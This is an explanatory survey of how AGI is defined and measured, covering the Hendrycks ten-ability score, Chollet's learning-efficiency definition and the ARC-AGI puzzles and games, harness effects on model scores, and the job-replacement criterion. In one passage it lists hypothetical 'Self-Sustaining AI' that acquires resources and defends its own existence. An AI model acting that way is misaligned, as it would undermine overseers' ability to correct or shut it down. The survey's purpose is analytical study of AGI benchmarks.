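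Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten abilities on the broad abilities. They left out touch and bodily movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or motors. They applied this rule unevenly, since their list includes seeing and hearing, which also depend on sensors.

### The ten abilities and their tests

Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. The table shows the maximum for each part and the published scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

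| Ability | Parts and maximum points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | letters and words 1, comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2, induction 4, understanding other minds 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
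| Working memory | text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | associations 4, stories and events 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perception 4, generating images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
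| Speed | ten simple tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

Many of the knowledge tests are ordinary exams. A model earns both science points by getting the top grade on Advanced Placement exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology. American high-school students take these exams for university credit. For writing, the model needs four marks out of six on the essays in a common entrance test for graduate school. The mathematics ranges from five-digit sums to competition algebra and university calculus.

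The induction test uses Raven's matrices, in which the system works out the rule behind a grid of patterns. The adaptation test uses a card game in which the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong", then notice when the rule changes.

Working memory covers information the system has just received. The system might have to reverse a list, say which of several sounds it heard, or answer questions about a three-hour film. The storage tests take place in a new session. An examiner might introduce some fictional people, give the system 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask which one was the botanist. For retrieval, the system lists as many uses for a pencil as it can in a minute. It must also keep invented answers below 5% on a benchmark of short factual questions.

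The visual tests include finding a path through a maze and drawing a horse with eight legs. In the auditory tests, the system transcribes noisy speech and picks the higher of two notes. The speed tests compare the system's times, including any time spent "thinking", with those of an average well-educated adult.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with most of the gain in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It scored no higher on speed or on either kind of long-term memory. Neither model scored any points for avoiding invented facts.

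These scores are inexact. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that examiners can use whatever tests are best at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means that two examiners can reach different totals for the same model. Some of the scoring is also coarse. In visual perception, a system gets two points for mastering one of five tasks and four points only for mastering all five, so mastering four earns no more than mastering one.

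Most well-educated adults would also fall short of 100%. Only people in the top tenth of the population earn full marks for induction, and without special tools, few people could produce a short video of a bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents someone "highly proficient" in everything the test covers, which is more than a university degree implies. GPT-5's 57% therefore does not mean it had 57% of a typical graduate's abilities.

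### No published scores for 2026 models

In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no score appears to have been published for any model released in 2026. The best-known score under this definition is therefore for a model more than a year old. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better with suitable software around it, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

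Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, estimated a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI is coming in 2028"). The authors thought that only continual learning, the ability to keep storing new knowledge after training, needed a research breakthrough. They expected ordinary engineering to close the other gaps.

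### What an average can hide

Suppose one system has full marks on nine abilities but scores zero on the tenth because it cannot store new memories, while another scores 90% on all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean, so both systems score 90%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give the first system 0% because one zero makes the product zero, and the second 90%. Taking the lowest of the ten scores would give the same two results.

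| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on nine abilities, 0% on memory storage | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% on nine abilities, 1% on memory storage | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| 90% on all ten abilities | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An employer would quickly notice the difference, because the system without memory storage would need the firm's rules again at the start of every session. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, comparing the problem to amnesia, and warn that the total score "could be misleading". They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it.

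Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total. He uses a family of averages in which a number *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati calculates the average for values of p from −1 to 1 and then averages the results. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the current version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper.)

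Fourati's method does expose an unbalanced profile, but the exact numbers mean little. GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. A replacement 1,000 times larger would still represent almost no ability, yet it would double the 16%. The final 24% partly depends on the same choice. Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since an easier set of puzzles would have produced higher scores and favoured the ordinary average of 58% instead.

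He also applies the geometric mean to the parts within each ability. GPT-5's score for hearing then falls from 60% to about 1%, because it earned nothing for speech sounds, rhythm or musical judgement. But a model that transcribes speech as well as people do is not almost deaf. Similarly, a deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean across the ten abilities zero, but that wouldn't mean she lacked general intelligence. An averaging formula can't determine whether a gap matters, because that depends on what is missing and whether the system can work around it.

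### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues give every ability 10 points because they do not know which abilities matter most in a machine, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights affect the total considerably. GPT-5 averages about 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 40% on the other seven abilities. Doubling the weight of the first three and reducing the others equally would raise its total from 57% to 74%. Halving the weight of the first three instead would lower it to about 49%.

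Even with equal weights, someone has to decide what counts as one ability. McGrew's table of 16 abilities has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as two. If they had counted it as one and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. Within the abilities, discovering a hidden rule and adapting when it changes is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Equal weighting is a reasonable start when nobody knows the right weights, but it doesn't justify treating the difference between, say, 94% and 97% as meaningful.

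### Whether human abilities are the right ones for machines

Factor analysis groups abilities by how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) investigated this by analysing language models' test scores as if the models were people. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. Krakauer also cites an analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which one factor accounted for about 66%.

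This may not mean that machines have a *g* of their own, let alone a stronger one than people have, because newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, which makes all the scores rise together, and the models learn from overlapping collections of text. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores reflected achievement, much like a person's acquired knowledge, and found little evidence that the models could reason about new problems. When Krakauer divided the models by release date and used four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The later group had only four models, so the fall is only suggestive.

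The benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis cover knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, but none measures whether a model can remember last week's conversation. A strong common factor among these benchmarks is therefore compatible with GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage, and it is no reason to skip tests of abilities they don't cover.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that reasoning tests predict a person's results on other tests but might not do so for AI. They treat each test as a direct measure of the ability it covers, in effect using the theory as a checklist. This is sensible, but a century of research on people cannot show that the list is complete for machines. Factor analysis relies on differences between people, so it tends to miss anything that nearly all adults do equally well. Todd suspects that a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI because some missing abilities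 are hard to test. His examples of tasks at which AI was still worse than almost everyone include organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it. The ten abilities include planning and understanding other minds, but not managing an unreliable contractor over several weeks.

### Tools in place of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues use "capability contortions" to mean workarounds in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. A model that cannot store memories can reread a huge amount of text each time it answers, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the internet. They consider such systems brittle. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and it stops working when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They therefore forbid search in the tests of common sense, memory storage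 and whether the model makes up facts, but allow it for questions about current affairs.

People also rely on tools. A reader of Todd's article objected that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, so human ability has no fixed level. A machine's score can also depend heavily on the software it runs with. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 under the standard procedure and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning between moves, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

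It is also hard to say where an ability ends and a tool begins. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might be an added module that continually adjusts a model's internal settings, which they would presumably count as an ability. But a model might instead keep notes in a file and consult them the next day. The rules for the storage tests forbid "external tools", giving internet search as the example, so it is unclear whether the file is allowed. An examiner who allowed it could raise the same model's score by up to ten points. Forbidding tools makes sense for finding out what a model lacks, but an employer deciding whether to use the model would want to see it work with its notes.

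### AGI and Replacement AI

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from several other kinds of AI, some of which could arrive before it. Pandemic AI could design and produce dangerous new pathogens, and Cyberwarfare AI could carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. Self-Sustaining AI could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. Recursive AI could, without human help, do all the research needed to create much more advanced AI. Superintelligence would greatly exceed people in virtually every domain. Replacement AI would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete.

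Replacement AI is close to the obsolescence criterion, while Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "AGI" for AI with the abilities of one well-educated person. Replacement AI has to do physical work at a competitive price, but neither physical ability nor price affects the AGI score. Replacement AI also needs the specialised knowledge of a whole economy. A system could earn full marks for general knowledge without knowing enough pharmacology to run a hospital pharmacy. It might learn quickly, as an educated adult can train for a new profession, but the tests do not check whether it could complete several years of training.

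The score does not measure whether a system can work independently either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition excludes autonomy and does not specify whether performing tasks when prompted is enough. A system could therefore reach 100% by answering every test question perfectly, even if it never started a task without instructions. A firm that used it would still need someone to decide what it should do next.

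## Learning unfamiliar tasks: Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

Hendrycks and colleagues' ability tests mostly measure what a system can already do. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence because developers can supply it in advance. He published a set of puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation he later started with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder tests. The latest is ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra's score varied so much with the harness.

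### How developers can buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes two ways to "buy" skill for a machine. One is to build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did for chess, and the other is to add training data. He imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and copies the action from the stored situation most like the current one. With enough examples it would play very well, but it would be no better than before at handling situations unlike those examples.

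Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to win. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program's skill may come entirely from the general ability of its programmers. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task cannot demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

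### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how much each task requires it to generalise. Priors are the share of a task's solution that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. A fast learner that has absorbed everything useful after ten lessons gains no more experience from further repetition, while a slow learner that needs 100 lessons gains experience from all of them.

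Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one has the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule that fits both is "true if positive". If the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails, so the task requires some generalisation. A longer program that copies the label of the nearest training example would succeed.

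In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

A task's value is how much the examiner cares about it, and the final measure is an average over all tasks in the chosen range. For example, suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.3 units of experience and scores 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. The second needs 0.7 and scores 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. They are equally skilled, but the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task. A third system, whose developers built in nearly the whole solution, would score close to zero because it has almost nothing left to generalise.

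Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter did, so nobody can compute his formula exactly either. He disagrees with them about which tasks to include. He thinks intelligence only has meaning relative to a range of tasks, and that AI researchers should use the range people can learn. The examiner has to choose the tasks and their values, a choice he acknowledges is subjective.

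Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive idea. The definition gives little credit for skills that employers pay for. A system that started with every skill of a good accountant but learned nothing afterwards would score very poorly.

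### The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet could not calculate priors and experience, so he designed a test meant to hold them constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1, assumes only knowledge that psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early. This includes knowing that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, how to count small numbers, and what "inside" means. The test uses no words and no pictures of familiar things. Each puzzle has its own rule and only about three worked examples, and Chollet kept some puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

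The small puzzle below is based on one of Chollet's. R is a red square, B is a blue square and a dot is an empty square.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Example 2 | · B · · R · | · B R · · · |
| Test | B · · · R R | ? |

The first example fits the rule "move red three squares to the right", but the second doesn't, because red moves two squares to the left. The rule "move red towards blue until they touch" fits both. In the test, the solver also has to move the two adjacent red squares together as one object, which gives B R R · · ·. The real puzzles are two-dimensional grids of up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours. Under the original rules, the solver had three attempts to produce the whole output grid, including its size, and an attempt failed if even one square was wrong.

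ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### High scores and the problem of practice

The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the three tests, dates the breakthrough to 2024. Language models made rapid progress once developers trained them to reason at length before answering. On ARC-AGI-2, leading models' scores rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. ARC Prize verified the 92.5% score, which GPT-5.6 Sol achieved.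 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for Sol's successor, reports 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC Prize suspects that models did some of this by training on similar puzzles. A developer, or a model, can generate millions of them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. During testing, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use the same colour code, but the test instructions mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, though not that Google trained on it deliberately.

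A narrow system can also do well on these tests. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, very small by current standards, that trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with training and testing together taking a little over four hours on one chip, but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a program with no neural network.

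These results support the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had not established whether the scores predicted performance at anything else. ARC Prize now points out that ARC-AGI-1 detected the first reasoning models in late 2024, before such models made coding tools much more useful. This is some evidence that the test measured more than skill at coloured-grid puzzles, but it concerns only one family of systems and does not show that a 76% score from a purpose-built model indicates broad ability.

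### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has a few controls, which may include five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a square. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a shape moves, discover that this shape can push another, and eventually find that pushing the second shape into a corner ends the level. Later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

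*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, explains the change of format as a move from static to interactive reasoning, which also requires exploration, memory and the ability to find a goal. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private and made them different from the 25 public ones so that practising on the public games would help less.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. On each level, ARC Prize divides a human action count by the machine's count and squares the result:

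level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

If the human count is 10 actions, a machine that also takes 10 scores 100% for the level. A machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops the machine at about 50 actions to save money. A machine that beats the human count gets a small bonus, but its score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A machine that matches the human count on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A machine that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human scores only 25%.

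*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that this rule counts only actions in the game, however long the system computes between them. Its subtitle attributes the scores more to perception than to planning, whereas ARC Prize intended to test reasoning. The dispute matters because human players see each grid as a picture, while the models receive it as text.

ARC Prize changed its human baseline soon after the release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. By April the baseline was roughly the median among players who completed the level. Claude Opus 4.6 then led with 0.50%, up from 0.25% in March. The easier comparison presumably explains at least part of that rise. Anthropic's Claude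 Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September.

### Do people score 100% or 48%?

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true because ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept the game if at least two of them completed every level. The 100% figure therefore means that somebody could solve each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

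If four of the ten testers match the human count on every level of a five-level game, each of them scores 100%. If the other six match it on the first two levels and then give up, each scores 3/15, or 20%. The average is then 52%, even though the game easily qualifies as one that humans can solve.

OpenAI made its estimate before Astra's release, in a discussion of the public games, and had an interest in a low human figure. The testers also had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game within a 90-minute session, which may have made some give up early. Still, the estimate affects what counts as reaching the human level. Astra probably passed the level of the average tester even with its lower score, 62.7%, because it earned that score on private games that are harder than the public ones. But it fell well short of the level of people who succeed at each game.

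### Why Astra has two scores

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises a long history so that the model can keep using it.

OpenAI had explained in July why this might matter. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

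The difference was even larger for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on one set of private games, according to how much reasoning effort the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
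| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. With no reasoning effort, Astra should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so part of the gain presumably comes from better handling of the game's history.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and OpenAI's launch page shows the two scores side by side, with a footnote about Astra's harness. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

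ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It also has good reason to distrust custom harnesses. In early tests, a harness from a team at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another, because the strategy the team had supplied did not transfer.

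That objection does not apply well to the Provider Adapter. OpenAI says the adapter's two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3 and that it uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The human testers also kept their thoughts between moves. The 99.9% figure is therefore the better measure of whether Astra can learn these games as people would use it, while the 62.7% figure is better for comparing it with other companies' models, such as Opus 5.

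### What Astra's efficiency leaves out

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human count on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even when they solved a game. Astra's notes help explain the result, because it invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned.

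But counting actions measures only the experience a system gains inside the game. Chollet's formula also divides by priors, which for Astra include anything useful it learned in training. ARC Prize tries to limit that advantage by keeping most of the games private, but it cannot calculate how much of a solution a commercial model already had. Human players also bring years of experience, often including video games, so prior experience can skew the comparison in either direction.

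The score also leaves out computing costs. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The action count reasonably measures how much a player has to try before understanding a game, but comparing energy use or money spent could reverse the conclusion about who was more efficient.

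### A perfect score without AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's result meets that standard for one kind of task, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, and each has fixed rules and a definite goal. The median successful human attempt took about eight minutes. Learning such a game falls far short of learning to run a clinic, where goals conflict and a mistake may not be noticed for months.

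Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that the foundation had described ARC-AGI-3 in those terms. Chollet himself claimed only that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The rise in scores from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months fits that description.

ARC Prize calls the distance between current AI and AGI the "residual gap", and it replaces each test as models catch up. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if the adapter score is accepted. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so scores on a new test start low. Those low scores identify a weakness, but they do not measure how far AI is from people overall. A high score later shows that developers have fixed that particular weakness.

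This resembles Shane Legg's proposed search for tasks on which a system still falls short of people. Astra's success removes one candidate, and each test has lasted less time than the one before, which suggests that such tasks are becoming harder to find, at least among puzzles and games on a small grid. Others may still exist, especially as one foundation is searching in a narrow format.

For its next test, ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Most people have never made an important invention, and hardly anyone can design a better AI system. If ordinary adults also failed the new test, a machine's low score would no longer show a gap between the machine and a typical person.

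## Making people unnecessary at work: the obsolescence criterion

Under the obsolescence criterion, AGI has arrived when AI has made people unnecessary in most practical work, whatever it scores on puzzles. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed a version in 2005, 13 years before OpenAI published its charter. GPT-6 Astra can learn a small game like those in ARC-AGI-3 about as efficiently as a person, but that doesn't show it meets the criterion, because hardly anyone earns a living from such games.

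### Why judge AI by its work?

Many people interested in AGI care about its effects, such as what would happen to wages. A government preparing for mass unemployment needs to know when machines could replace workers, and it would learn little about that from a score on an ability test. The Foresight Institute's *AI*, an essay on how close researchers are to human-level machines, notes that a test based on human jobs also answers the question of when AI will have a major economic impact.

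The criterion also requires no theory of intelligence. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, considered human intelligence too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI, so they adopted Nilsson's goal as a pragmatic alternative. An examiner who uses it doesn't have to decide whether long-term memory is one ability or two, or how much weight it deserves.

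An employer's choice is also harder to fake than an exam result. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes a version of the Turing test planned for the $100,000 Loebner Prize, in which a program had to convince half the judges that it was human during a 30-minute conversation. A few evasive tricks might be enough for that, but they would not get a program through a year of a company's bookkeeping. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, the new question is whether AI can "hold down a job". But employers may buy a system because competitors have one, or blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, so one firm's decision is weak evidence. Thousands of firms managing without people for several years would be much stronger evidence, because each would have lost money by being wrong.

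### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". In a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, he proposed that AI programs should be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and that researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. He took his examples from America's Job Bank, which had more than 1,500 entries according to his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. His examples include computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that this was far too difficult. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

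According to MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Nilsson then relaxed the test so that it was enough to show that people could automate the jobs, whether or not anyone had done so. One of his reasons was that many current jobs would probably disappear, as buggy-whip manufacturing did when cars replaced horses.

MIRI suggested carrying out the test by having examiners agree on a list of economically important jobs and set a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for American lorry drivers. No single person could pass a long list of these, so the test asks more of a machine than of any human. MIRI replied that many unusually able people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI should be able to train much faster. This is a reasonable defence of the high standard. The exams are a weaker part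 of the plan because, like the bar exam, they were designed for people, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that such tests take the basic features of human intelligence for granted. For example, a driving examiner doesn't check whether candidates can recognise a child in a Halloween costume, because human candidates can.

### What OpenAI's charter requires

Jack Clark (2018), who worked at OpenAI, included its recently published charter in his testimony to the US Congress in April 2018. The charter's definition of AGI, which leaves much unspecified, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

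"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that only drafts work for someone else to check. Human employees have supervisors too, so a fair reading is that the system should need no more supervision than the person it would replace. In their post *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead. They probably did not intend a weaker requirement, because they went on to describe a system that needs only minimal human input. Taken alone, though, "automated" could be weaker, since it also describes a dishwasher, which is not autonomous.

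The plural "systems" could refer to copies of one system that outperforms people at most work, or to thousands of different systems that together do so. Under the second reading, a large enough collection of narrow programs would count as AGI. Brockman and Sutskever compare AGI to a "hyper-effective company", but that leaves both readings open, since a company can do many things by employing many specialists.

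"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or price. Most customers would choose a system that translates only as well as a good translator but costs a hundredth as much. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes AI that can reproduce what a human does at any cost from AI that is as cheap as a human and usable in the same situations. Only the second kind would make people unnecessary. The charter's definition concerns ability rather than replacement, so it matches the obsolescence criterion only if better performance would let firms do without people.

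The "humans" in the definition might be average workers or the best in their field, and they might have AI tools of their own. Suppose a system writes better contracts than a lawyer working alone, but a lawyer using the system writes even better ones. The firm then has a reason to keep its lawyer, even though the system outperforms lawyers in one sense. It is therefore more useful for the obsolescence criterion to compare the system alone with the system and a person together. People become unnecessary when adding one no longer improves the result enough to justify the wage.

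"Economically valuable work" includes physical work, because the charter does not restrict it to tasks done at a desk. It might also include unpaid work that has economic value, such as looking after one's own children. The charter does not specify a date either, so the work could be what people did in 2018 or what they do in the year someone applies the definition. "Most" presumably means more than half, but this could be more than half of all tasks, jobs, working hours or wages.

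OpenAI has also described AGI without mentioning work. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the company's 2026 principles emphasise AGI far less than the charter did.

### The drop-in remote worker

Some people in AI leave out manual work and speak of a "drop-in remote worker", a system that a firm could hire much like a remote contractor, with a company account, a briefing and about the same amount of supervision. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a similar but higher standard for "full" AGI, which would match top experts without help or oversight. It could do any job that people do mainly by computer or phone at least as well as they do, and probably faster and more cheaply.

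This version is easier to check than the charter's. The firm gives the system the same software, documents and colleagues that it would give a person, then looks at the results after six months. But the definition excludes dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides, so a system could meet it while a large part of the workforce remained as necessary as before.

The standard also tends to rise. In 2022, someone who needed a short computer program might have hired a freelancer. Now the same person would probably try a chatbot first and advertise the job only if it failed. The jobs that people still advertise are therefore the ones today's AI does poorly. A system could do most of the remote jobs of 2022 and still fail at most of those on offer today.

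### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025 the AI policy writer Dean Ball saw a large leap in coding tools, especially those using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to the newsletter *AI #147*. He then claimed that Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, reported this claim and rejected it in a January 2026 post.

Cotra objected that people do useful cognitive work that Opus 4.5 could not yet do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Such a failure matters under the definition she quotes from Wikipedia, which requires a system to match people at "virtually all cognitive tasks", but much less under the charter, which requires only "most" work. Her better reason, given in a footnote, is that AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, so they succeeded less often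 at long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts at single tasks. These weaknesses matter in a large share of jobs, because much of an employee's value after a year comes from knowing the firm's customers, systems and past mistakes.

Enthusiasm for a tool may also reflect the tasks its users do. *AI #149* quotes a frustrated programmer who suspected that people calling the model AGI were using it for a narrow set of tasks. Programming is only one of Nilsson's examples, and Opus 4.5 could not wash dishes or repair an engine. Ball's claim is therefore hard to defend if the charter includes physical work, and doubtful even if it doesn't.

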